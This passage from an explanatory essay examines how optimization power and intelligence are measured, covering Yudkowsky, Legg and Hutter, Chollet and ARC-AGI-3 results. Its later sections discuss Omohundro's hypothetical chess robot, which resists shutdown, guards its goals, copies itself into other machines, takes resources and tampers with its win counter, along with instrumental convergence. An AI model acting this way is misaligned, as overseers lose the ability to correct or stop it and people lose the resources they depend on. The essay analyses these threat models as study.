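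The critic pointed out that exhaustive search would then have one score after ten minutes and another after ten years. The poster accepted this, since the score belongs to a whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm alone. The formula therefore already accounts for resource use, but only where it affects the outcome. If two systems reach the same result and one uses a thousand times as much electricity, they score the same unless electricity use matters to the ranking.

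Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's notice, considered a variant of Yudkowsky's division by resources that measures a system's power in bits per second. He immediately saw that making a desk calculator a billion times faster would make it a billion times more powerful by this measure, but not intelligent.

### Luck, and what ten bits prove

Suppose somebody buys one of a million raffle tickets, wants to win, and wins. By the formula, this is a 20-bit result, although the winner did nothing to bring it about except buy the ticket.

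A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a related problem using a simplified Rubik's cube. It has eight states: six equally bad, one better, and one solved. A machine that solves it scores 3 bits. If it solves the cube again, the two results together score 6 bits, because only one of the 64 possible pairs of results is as good. It is convenient that the scores of independent problems add up, but the commenter found it odd to say that the machine becomes more powerful each time it runs.

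The commenter solved this by separating the optimization a machine exerts on one occasion from its power, which is its expected average. If a second machine sometimes leaves the cube in the next-best state, it gets 2 bits on those occasions and 3 on the others. Scores of 2, 2 and 3 average 2⅓ bits, but this may underestimate the power of a machine that almost always succeeds and did unusually badly in those trials. The distinction also resolves the raffle case, because a one-in-a-million chance of 20 bits gives the ticket holder an average of about 0.00002 bits.

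Yudkowsky's own remedy for cases involving chance is to judge the plan instead of the outcome, by asking what fraction of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. This requires a utility function and reliable probabilities. If the planner has better information than the observer, the observer will underestimate the planner's power. The chief sign of this would be that the planner regularly does better than the observer expected.

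Yudkowsky also said that his number "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", meaning that it measures how strongly an outcome supports the presence of an optimizer. A commenter replied that this repeats a common mistake about p-values, which give the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed by chance. Bayes' rule uses the probability of the actual result if there is an optimizer, divided by its probability if there isn't. Suppose we know any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome then shows there is no optimizer, even though the chance of doing at least that well at random is only 1 in 1,024.

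The commenter allowed that the claim might work if an optimizer were equally likely to score any number of bits, and was right that this assumption needs stating. Under it, the claim mostly holds. Suppose an optimizer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1,000 bits. It then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring between 10 and 11, while a random process has a 1 in 2,048 chance. So a score in this range only about doubles the odds that an optimizer is present, rather than multiplying them by 1,024. But each further bit doubles the odds again, and a score between 20 and 21 bits multiplies them by about 2,100. High scores are therefore strong evidence, though weaker than the number of bits suggests.

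### Putting the size of preferences back

Yudkowsky's number depends only on how the outcomes are ranked. The opening post of *How to measure optimisation power* called this a weakness, because an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is 10,000 bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. One reply was that such cases arise from the problem being solved. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to get one of them, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01.

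*Order-theoretic optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, defends the emphasis on order. A system is optimizing if its state moves up a ranking as time passes, so an ordering of states and an ordering of times are enough to tell whether it is optimizing. Comparing how strongly two systems optimize usually requires something more, such as a probability measure or a utility function.

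In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposes that optimizing a system means making its state shorter to describe in a fixed code. The code gives the shortest descriptions to the states with the highest utility.

If four states have utilities 0, 0, 1 and 2, raising 2 to the power of each utility gives 1, 1, 2 and 4. Dividing these by their sum, 8, gives probabilities of 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The code with the shortest average length for these probabilities uses 3, 3, 2 and 1 bits, for example 110, 111, 10 and 0. Each length is 3 minus the state's utility. So an action that raises expected utility by 1 shortens the average description under this code by one bit, and maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected description length. The construction works for any utility function as long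 as the sum is finite.

Wentworth split the expected length into the entropy of the state, which is lower the more predictable the state is, and a measure of how far the actual probabilities are from those built into the code. If the four states are equally likely, these parts are 2 bits and 0.25 bits. If the system is certain to be in the best state, they are 0 bits and 1 bit. The total falls from 2.25 bits to 1, so an agent can gain by making the world more predictable even while the actual probabilities move further from those in the code.

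This translation between two theories is useful, but it doesn't meaningfully measure optimization. If we double every utility, the preferences stay the same, but the descriptions of the worst and best states differ by 4 bits instead of 2. Yudkowsky had rejected average utility as a measure of intelligence for this reason. His own method gives 2 bits for reaching the best of four states, however we scale the utilities.

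*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) compares such proposals and looks for a measure that uses utilities without depending on their scale. One candidate is based on the share of the utility expected by default, counted upward from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 5 and 10, reaching the best scores 0.58 bits, because it accounts for 10 of the 15 units. But the score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome is impossible. Adding an impossible outcome of −1,000 raises the score to 1.58 bits, almost exactly the score on Yudkowsky's measure. The post wrongly claims that adding such an outcome could make the score as low as one likes. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the differences between the other utilities matter less, and the score approaches that of Yudkowsky's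 measure, which the candidate was meant to improve on.

A sequel in August 2023 listed what a good measure should do:

- A slight change in the probabilities or utilities should change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number should not affect it.
- Adding the same number to all utilities should not affect it.
- An action that leaves expected utility unchanged should score zero.
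- An action with higher expected utility should always score higher.
- The score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its possible results.

Yudkowsky's measure fails several of these. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. Another has an even chance of producing the best or the worst, so its expected utility is 2. But the first action scores 0.58 bits, while the gamble averages 0.79. The gamble scores higher because the best outcome is rare by default, and the measure ignores how much utility is lost when the gamble fails. Even doing nothing averages 0.72 bits, more than the action with the highest expected utility.

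The sequel proved that any measure meeting all six conditions is expected utility with a particular choice of zero point and unit. The sixth condition gives each outcome its own score, and the fifth makes these scores rank gambles as the utilities do. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two sets of numbers that rank all gambles identically can differ only in their zero point and unit.

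People call this an impossibility result because the project's seventh condition was that the measure be interesting and not merely repeat expected utility. That condition is informal, so the theorem doesn't quite rule out a good measure. A clever choice of unit might still be illuminating, but the post presented its result as moderately strong evidence against the search.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up the condition about averages. His score is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would produce an expected utility at least as high as the agent's, so disturbing the world more than necessary doesn't raise its score. If a switch has an even chance of being right and an agent raises this to 90%, the score is 0.74 bits. At 99%, it is 2.33 bits. At 100%, which Yudkowsky scored at 1 bit, it is infinite, because the formula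 treats any change that makes a possible outcome impossible as infinitely large.

### Power in the formal work of 2026

Several papers from 2026 distinguish stronger from weaker optimizers without using Yudkowsky's formula. One of them, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, starts from a probability distribution p over states of the world and a number k for optimizing power. At k = 0, the distribution stays p. As k grows without limit, probability concentrates in the states the agent values highly, and the agent's expected value approaches its maximum.

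The definition requires both because expected value alone can mislead when there is no limit to how good a state can be. For example, an agent might have a 1 in 2^k chance of reaching a state worth 4^k and otherwise end up in a worthless state. Its expected value, 2^k, grows without limit as k increases, even though the agent almost always achieves nothing. The definition excludes such agents. But k only labels stronger and weaker versions of one optimizer, so it can't be used to compare different optimizers.

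In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the corresponding number is λ, which can be read as optimization pressure. The agent chooses among policies, or rules of behaviour, and the baseline gives every policy the same probability. The higher λ is, the further the agent can move from that baseline toward the policies that score best on its objective. This resembles Yudkowsky's random draw, except that the draw is over policies rather than outcomes. The paper also counts bits, but they measure how much information the designers provide about what they want.

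*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) comes closer to measuring what a system can do. Its definition requires that power reflect "steering, not luck", so power depends on the ability to change outcomes, not on how valuable the available outcomes already are. Winning a raffle would therefore not count as power. The definition also requires that an adviser whose messages have no effect on events have exactly zero power, even if its predictions always come true.

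## Natural selection and the human engineer: efficiency and breadth

Measured in bits of optimization, natural selection has achieved more than any human engineer. It produced the butterfly and the human brain, which nobody can build from raw materials. Yet in *Optimization*, Yudkowsky called evolution stupid by human standards because it uses so many resources to get its results.

Evolution tests a design by producing it. A variant gene has to appear in an animal, which must then live, breed or die before the gene becomes more or less common. An engineer can reject most designs without building any, since knowing that a thin beam will buckle rules out every bridge that depends on one. Yudkowsky called this "abstracting over the search space" in the post of 28 October 2008 that named his definition of intelligence. He cited the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, who thought a graduate student could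 achieve more in an hour than evolution could in a billion years.

*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, gives rough figures. Natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything at all and millions of years to produce a complex design from scratch. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

A fair comparison would give natural selection and human engineers the same resources. In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined human engineers with as much time and as many experiments as evolution has had, 3.85 billion years and about 10⁴⁴ experiments, and claimed that their products would be overwhelmingly better than biology. Nobody can run this test, but what modern science has achieved in five hundred years makes the claim plausible.

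Yudkowsky distinguished a designer's abilities from those of its design, noting that Deep Blue's programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. He was answering the objection that evolution must be efficient because it built human beings, which he said confuses the two. Only an AI that rewrote its own code would be both designer and design.

One commenter's better objection was that evolution has also improved its own methods. Sexual reproduction, for example, brings together useful genes from different lines of descent. Yudkowsky accepted this example but thought such improvements were rare and no cleverer than the ideas a good programmer has in the first ten minutes.

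He also rejected a suggestion he had heard from a senior AI researcher to measure an AI's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, because these are resources the AI uses. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had similarly complained that managers counted lines of code as output when they should have counted them as resources used.

Another commenter noticed that dividing optimization power by the resources a system uses can give odd results. Suppose a supercomputer thinks like a nine-year-old, and a phone with a thousandth of its resources thinks like an eight-year-old. Most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent, but the phone would score far higher. Yudkowsky could answer that we should talk about optimization power when we care about impact, and about intelligence when we care how well a system uses its resources. But then optimization power,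 rather than intelligence, matters most for the safety of a powerful AI.

### The bee, the beaver and the tiger

Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Yudkowsky grouped Deep Blue with the bee and the beaver because it worked only in the domain its programmers had built it for.

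Natural selection meets the breadth condition. It can act on anything that affects, however indirectly, how many descendants a gene leaves, so the same process produced both the bee and the beaver. Natural selection is inefficient, though, while the beaver is efficient but narrow, so the definition of intelligence needs to require both efficiency and breadth.

Yudkowsky used an asteroid and a tiger to explain why breadth matters in a conflict. An asteroid heading for Earth doesn't respond to anything we do, and with enough warning we could divert it with a can of black paint. A tiger is harder to stop, because it chases prey that runs and waits below prey that climbs a tree. But poisoned meat would kill it, since nothing in its evolution or experience prepared it for poison. Similarly, Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue by kicking it off the table. This would have taken far less optimization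 than winning at chess, but the machine had no model of tables or feet and could not have resisted.

In October 2008, a commenter replied that people fall for poisoned meat too, and gave the example of the opaque mortgage securities that had just helped to bring down the banks. Yudkowsky thought this was more like outrunning the tiger than poisoning it, because a buyer of bad securities is up against other people on the same level and can fight back if he thinks of it. The distinction is useful, but it makes breadth depend on what a mind could come to understand, which is harder to observe than what it does.

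Breadth also has limits. Mathematicians have proved "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Most possible universes are featureless heat baths with nothing to learn. Yudkowsky therefore described the domain of human intelligence as fairly simple processes in orderly, lawful universes.

He didn't say how to count domains, so someone could split chess into openings, middlegames and endgames and conclude that Deep Blue was competent in three domains.

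### Hanson's production function

Hanson thought that "dividing by the resources used" made little sense, and proposed a production function instead. In economics, a production function gives output as a function of all the inputs, such as a farm's harvest as a function of land, labour and fertiliser. It shows how much one more unit of an input adds while the others stay the same. Intelligence would be one of the features that affect output.

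Random guessing shows why he had a point. Each extra bit takes twice as many guesses, so the method yields about 0.01 bits per guess over a thousand guesses and 0.00002 over a million. Dividing bits by guesses makes the same method look 500 times less intelligent when it runs longer.

Yudkowsky agreed that the division was naive, and gave his own example in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. Suppose two minds have the same preferences and work in the same domain. One achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion arithmetic operations, and the other achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but the second is probably better designed, since later bits are usually harder to get. If the first mind had to double its work for every extra bit, as a random guesser does, it would reach only 41 bits with two trillion operations.

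A reader pointed out that we don't know how either mind would do with the other's budget. The second might achieve nothing with one trillion operations. The reader suggested that the measure should include the ability to use extra resources well.

Yudkowsky still had several doubts about production functions:

- Economists add up different outputs by using market prices, but somebody has to set the prices. A society with stupid hedge funds gets stupid valuations.
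- Many products of thought don't add up. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and a drug design or a hypothesis has no natural unit.
- A creative mind often finds a way around the intermediate steps, so a diagram of inputs and outputs goes out of date as soon as the mind has a good idea.
- Data on what employers pay for a high IQ cover only differences between humans. As he asked, how much would anyone pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund?

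He also considered a principle from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that an AI that divides its computing power well between tasks can't gain by moving a little from one task to another. We could use this to compare the parts of an AI, but it doesn't tell us how good the whole is. If a mind would give up two units of processing for one unit of memory, memory may really be twice as valuable, or the mind may be half as good at using its processor.

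Yudkowsky asked whether a production function was much less naive, since it also divides output by input, only in small increments. It is less naive, because it allows a different rate at each level of input, as the random guesser requires. But Hanson had admitted that even for humans it is hard to work out how output varies with IQ and task, and that he didn't know how to extend his approach to arbitrary systems.

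Yudkowsky eventually conceded that dividing by total resources was "handwaving", a way of saying that resources matter. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with every amount of resources. If one does better with few resources and the other with many, neither ranks higher. This ordering is enough to place human engineers above natural selection, but it doesn't give either a score.

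### Ten billion dollars

The Singularity Institute kept the division anyway. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the institute in the early 2010s, defended it in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* with a thought experiment. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve his goals in many more circumstances, but nobody would say he had become more intelligent. He therefore defined intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. By 2013 the institute had changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That year, *What is Intelligence?*, published by MIRI, repeated the formula as an imprecise working definition, arguing that engineers had made progress on self-driving cars for decades without agreeing on what counted as one.

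Money is an easy case, because a bank account is plainly not part of its owner's mind. In 2008, a commenter on *Optimization* raised harder ones. With a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, he might be able to build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island he could build only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle. He asked whether there could ever be a standard for judging whether a wagon in 1850 requires "better" or "more" optimization processes than a car in 1950.

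It is hard to decide what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its resources. One reader of Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson suggested that a resource is anything that could serve several goals, but that can't be used for one without being lost to the others. By this test, money and computing time are resources, but a skill is not, because using it doesn't use it up. Much later, another commenter worried that the definition of an intelligent agent was circular, because it mentions resources, and what counts as a resource depends on what an agent can do with it. For example, a diamond is useless to someone dying of thirst in a desert.

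### One model, two scores

AI researchers ran into the same problem in 2026, when they tested language models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the organisation ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. A program called a harness shows the model each position, passes the model's moves to the game and controls what the model remembers between moves.

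ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

Dividing by resources widens the gap between the two runs. The 62.7% run cost $26,098 and the 99.9% run $18,817, so the first scored 2.4 percentage points per thousand dollars and the second 5.3. Muehlhauser divided by resources to cancel out the effect of the gift, but the harness is more like a skill than a sum of money, since the model can use it in every game without using it up.

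The harness even mattered more than how much the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. TNW also corrected its own comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

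OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness hides what a model can do. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and its history condensed. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

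ARC Prize justifies the Standard harness by arguing that models from different companies should face the same conditions, and that a truly general AI should be able to win under them. But nobody would test a human player by erasing her thoughts after each move, which is a reason to prefer the Provider Adapter for measuring what the whole system can do. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, provided none of them depends on a kind of memory it removes.

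ARC Prize also tried a third setup in which Astra could write and run code. In one maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, plan fights and predict patrols. ARC Prize credited the result to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no computer to program. But Astra wrote those tools during the test, so if they count as resources, so do the notes a human makes on paper.

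The choice of resource can also reverse an efficiency ranking. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than ARC Prize's median human tester on 96% of levels, but the humans would almost certainly be more efficient in energy. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game before bonuses, and it estimated that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity, about 19,000 times less.

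### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had built breadth into a formula before Yudkowsky wrote his posts. They wanted a measure that would apply to humans, animals and machines, and they explained in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that IQ is unsuitable because it only compares a person with a group of other people. They took their method from experiments on animals. Nobody can tell a rat what its task is, so experimenters reward it for doing the right thing, and the same method works for a machine that doesn't understand language. Legg and Hutter admitted that such a test has a drawback, because it mixes solving a task with finding out what the task is.

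The formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

V(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can produce. The terms are:

- **π**, the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action after everything the agent has seen and done so far.
- **μ**, an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in response.
- **V(π, μ)**, the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards at different times have different weights.
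- **K(μ)**, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- **2^(−K(μ))**, the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit of program.

An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that earns 80% of the possible reward there on average adds about 0.0008 to its score. The weights sum to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

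The sum accounts for breadth without anyone having to divide the world into domains. But the formula, like their verbal definition, ignores the resources an agent uses. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical design by Hutter that no real computer could run. MIRI's article suggested combining the two approaches by fixing a standard distribution of preferences and environments and adding a penalty for resource use. The combined measure would also give more weight to environments people care about, such as those that involve doing science in our solar system.

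Legg and Hutter also differ from Yudkowsky about whose goals count. In their formula, the environment sets the goal through the rewards it gives. A brilliant player who prefers beautiful draws to victories would score badly in an environment that rewards only wins, but Yudkowsky's measure would rate her by her own preferences.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard found a problem with the reference machine. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that a suitable machine can make almost the whole score depend on any single environment. To see how, take an environment that pays the full reward for always pressing the left of two buttons:

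1. Build a machine that produces this environment when it receives the one-bit program "1". The environment then has a weight of 1/2.
2. Make the machine run forever, producing nothing, on any program that starts with between one and ten 0s followed by a 1.
3. Let it run every other program normally, but only after eleven 0s. This makes all other programs 11 bits longer, so their combined weight is less than 1/1,000.

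A device that always presses the left button now scores at least 0.5, while an agent that always presses the wrong button here but does perfectly everywhere else scores less than 0.001.

Changing the machine or programming language can lengthen the shortest program by up to a fixed number of bits. People often ignore this constant, but here it appears in an exponent, so 11 extra bits reduce a weight by a factor of 2,048. Legg and Hutter warned that the choice of machine could affect how agents compare, and Hibbard showed that the formula needs a restriction on that choice.

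He also complained that a lucky first move in a simple environment can count for more than excellent play in a difficult one. He questioned the preference for short programs too. It makes sense when the programs are explanations, because simpler explanations are better, but here they are tests, and longer ones are harder, so they arguably deserve more weight. With infinitely many environments, though, the weights must eventually shrink toward zero.

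Hibbard then tried a finite version, in which all environments of the same size have equal weight and none ever returns to an earlier state. Every agent gets the same score, because each environment has a twin that differs only in the reward for one action in one state. An agent can reach that state only once and behaves identically in both environments until it does, so any gain in one is offset in the other. If the rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 0.5, including one that acts at random.

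The result is a formal version of Yudkowsky's point about universes in which there is nothing to learn, because in Hibbard's collection of environments the past gives no information about the future. He recommended environments written in an ordinary programming language, with numbers for observations and actions and limits on program length. These would be more like the physical world, where similar situations tend to turn out similarly.

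Jan Leike and Hutter himself took the argument about reference machines further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They proved that any agent a computer can run, however dull, gets nearly the highest possible score on some reference machine. They also showed that a version of AIXI that is the best agent on one machine can score close to the bottom on another. They concluded that the score is entirely subjective. It can still be useful to someone with good reasons for choosing a particular machine, but those reasons have to come from outside the formula, as the choice of measure does in Yudkowsky's.

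### Intelligence as learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from those it had met. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten thousand, they are equally skilled, but the first learned more efficiently.

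Chollet separated intelligence from skill because designers can give a system enough built-in knowledge or practice to do almost any particular task well, even if it cannot learn a new one. On this view, Deep Blue's skill at chess is evidence mainly of its programmers' intelligence.

This definition avoids part of Hanson's objection because it specifies which resources count. ARC-AGI-3 applies it by counting moves, which measure how much experience of a game the player needed. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI would still need more moves than people even when it could finish the games, but Astra's results showed otherwise. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't capture the complexity of the real world. So breadth remains a separate requirement, however quickly a system learns within one kind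 of test.

Chollet's definition also doesn't require the system to have preferences of its own. The tester chooses the task and decides what counts as success, so the definition could apply to a machine that only gives advice. Yudkowsky needed preferences because he wanted to predict what a powerful system would do to the world. If we know only that a system learns quickly, we can infer that it could become good at many things, but not which of them it will do.

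## The Outcome Pump: why the result comes to depend on the target

A system that can do many things well could do almost any of them, so its effect on the world depends on its target. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007), published a year before his definition of intelligence, illustrates this with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user chooses heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads. The Pump has no mind and doesn't understand English. It can't break the laws of physics, and if the user asks for something too unlikely, it breaks down before the outcome occurs.

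The user can also set a different reset chance for each outcome. If tails leads to a reset 1% of the time and heads 99% of the time, the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. Yudkowsky also imagined connecting the Pump to a machine that dispenses money. With a reset chance of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, the odds of getting $100 rather than $10 rise tenfold. The user can thus get a very large sum without knowing the most the machine could pay.

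In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is inside. He gives the Pump a photograph of her, uses its scanners to select her whole body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he presses the Pump's Regret Button, a reset is almost certain. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him before he can press it.

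Forbidding explosions doesn't help, because she then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The wish sounds safe because a human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building. Yudkowsky compared this to a mistake by some early biologists, who expected that selection for small populations would lead animals to breed less. When experimenters tried it in the laboratory, the animals cannibalized the young females.

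Each new condition adds one more of the user's judgements, and a complete list would have to cover every possible sequence of events. He wants his mother alive and unburned, and preferably not traumatised, as she would be if a giant purple monster carried her out. He would rather the family dog survived, but he would accept its death. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

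In May 2024 he added a note saying that people were misreading the essay. His point was about how much information a superintelligent machine's target would have to contain, and he had not claimed that the machine would fail to understand or predict what people value. An AI might know that nobody wanted the explosion, but this knowledge wouldn't prevent one unless the target took it into account.

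A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had the odds wrong, since fire crews rescue people far more often than gas explosions throw them clear. Suppose the mother has a 1 in 10 chance of rescue and a one in a million chance of being thrown out by an explosion. If the user only asks for her to be outside within twenty minutes, rescue remains 100,000 times likelier than the explosion. This wish takes about 3.3 bits of optimization relative to what would have happened anyway. The explosion becomes likelier only if the settings weight it more than 100,000 times as heavily as rescue, for example by rewarding each extra metre of distance very heavily.

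Other readers replied that the Pump draws on physical chance rather than human experience, and that a spark in the right place may need less luck than a fire crew that arrives early. Nobody could settle this for an imaginary machine. But the commenter was right that the danger depends on how strongly the Pump steers outcomes as well as on the wish, so "no wish is safe" is too strong.

### The argument

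Yudkowsky's posts of 2007 to 2009 contain a general version of the argument:

1. A system's optimization power depends on its own preference ordering. If it reliably brings about what it ranks highest, it is powerful, whatever anyone else thinks of the result.
2. Any ordering can be plugged in. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer the future somewhere else.
3. More power means a narrower result, since each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that rank at least as high.
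4. Few orderings put the futures that people value at the top.
5. The target therefore decides whether a powerful system's result is good for people.

This is why Yudkowsky thought he could leave consciousness and "real" intelligence out of the subject. In *Optimization*, he wrote that the notion of a "powerful optimization process" is "necessary and sufficient to a discussion" of AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He also warned there that people use the word "good" both for what they want for its own sake and for whatever helps them get it. A powerful optimizer will be very good at finding ways to get what it wants, but it may not want anything people would call good.

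The claims that power depends on a system's own ordering of outcomes and that more power means a narrower result come directly from the way Yudkowsky counts bits. The other two premises need separate support, because whether great ability can go with any ordering depends on which systems can exist, and whether few orderings suit people depends on what people value. Even together, the four premises don't imply that a badly chosen target leads to a bad result.

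### Twenty features of the future

Suppose the future consists of twenty yes-or-no features, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible futures. People need ten particular features to be "yes". An AI cares only about the other ten and can set all of them as it likes. It therefore reaches one of the 1,024 futures it ranks highest, and scores 10 bits. People have everything they need in only one of those 1,024 futures.

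If the ten features that people need end up random, the chance of a good result is 1 in 1,024. But if they all start as "yes" and the AI leaves them alone, the result is certain to be good. The AI has the same ordering and scores the same 10 bits in both cases, so neither its ordering nor its power explains the difference.

The real future starts from the present, where people are already alive and the air already contains oxygen. So although a randomly drawn future would almost never contain living people, this doesn't by itself show that disaster is almost inevitable. The argument from counting possible futures also depends on the premise that a system pursuing its target disturbs things the target doesn't mention. This premise is hardly necessary in the story of the burning building, because the mother will probably die if nothing changes.

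A fairly small disturbance would be enough to make a bad result likely. If the AI randomises three of the ten features that people need, the chance that all ten are still right is 1 in 8. If each of the ten has an independent 10% chance of ending up wrong, the chance of a good result is about 35%.

### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) gave reasons to expect such disturbances. He argued that an AI with harmless goals can still do harm, because almost any goal gives a sufficiently advanced system a reason to do certain other things as well. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

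Omohundro presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), his example is a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he said, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He gave a reason for each kind of behaviour:

- **Self-improvement.** A better algorithm helps the robot in every later game. If its designers block access to its code, it has a reason to get around the barrier, perhaps by building another program to do the work.
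- **Protecting its goals.** A future version with different goals would play less chess. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later summary on Omohundro's site, adds that the robot would even resist a change that made it play checkers as well.
- **Protecting itself.** A robot that someone has turned off plays no more games.
- **Acquiring resources.** Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, and a goal about chess includes no concern for whoever had them before.

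Omohundro also considered a robot whose goal is to make the number in its record of games won as large as possible. It can cheat by raising the number without playing. He thought a goal about real games would avoid this. The difference also matters in the toy case, because designers who want ten features of the world to be "yes" may only manage to build a system whose goal is to have ten sensors report "yes".

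The drive to acquire resources comes closest to supplying the missing premise. An AI can harm people without being hostile to them if it has a use for the land, energy or material they depend on.

These drives can't apply to every program that has a goal. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, called a popular article that drew on Omohundro misguided, and treated his paper as a claim about the kind of AI that already existed. An ordinary chess program chooses only between chess moves, so it can't choose to stop someone from unplugging it. Omohundro limits his claim to sufficiently powerful systems, which must be able to predict how their actions affect the world and their own future. This condition makes his claim more plausible, but it also means that skill at chess is not enough to produce the drives.

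In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a more cautious version, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent has to resist. For example, most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so.

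Bostrom also gave exceptions. Better thinking isn't worth the resources it takes for an agent that can rely on good advice. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent may gain nothing by seeking more resources if it lacks the technology to collect them efficiently, or if rivals already hold them. Agents sometimes have reasons to change their goals, for example to convince others that they will keep a promise. With some targets, an agent has reason not to grow. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible.

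Bostrom was less sure than Omohundro that advanced systems would come to behave like ideal economic agents. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would want to remove faults such as circular preferences before anyone exploited them. Bostrom replied that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs, and saves the effort of correcting them.

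### Burning the neighbours' cells

The informal argument doesn't specify exactly when an agent would interfere with something it doesn't care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) answered this with a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their model, the world consists of separate regions, and the agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions. The agent's actions can consume or produce resources, and it can use resources from one region for actions in another.

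They proved that an agent may have to interfere with a region even if it has no preference about what happens there. All of its best plans do so if the region yields resources at no net cost and those resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. A slight preference for leaving the region alone won't protect it if the gain elsewhere is larger.

Their example, the Bit Universe, is similar to the toy case. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and releases one unit of energy. It can spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

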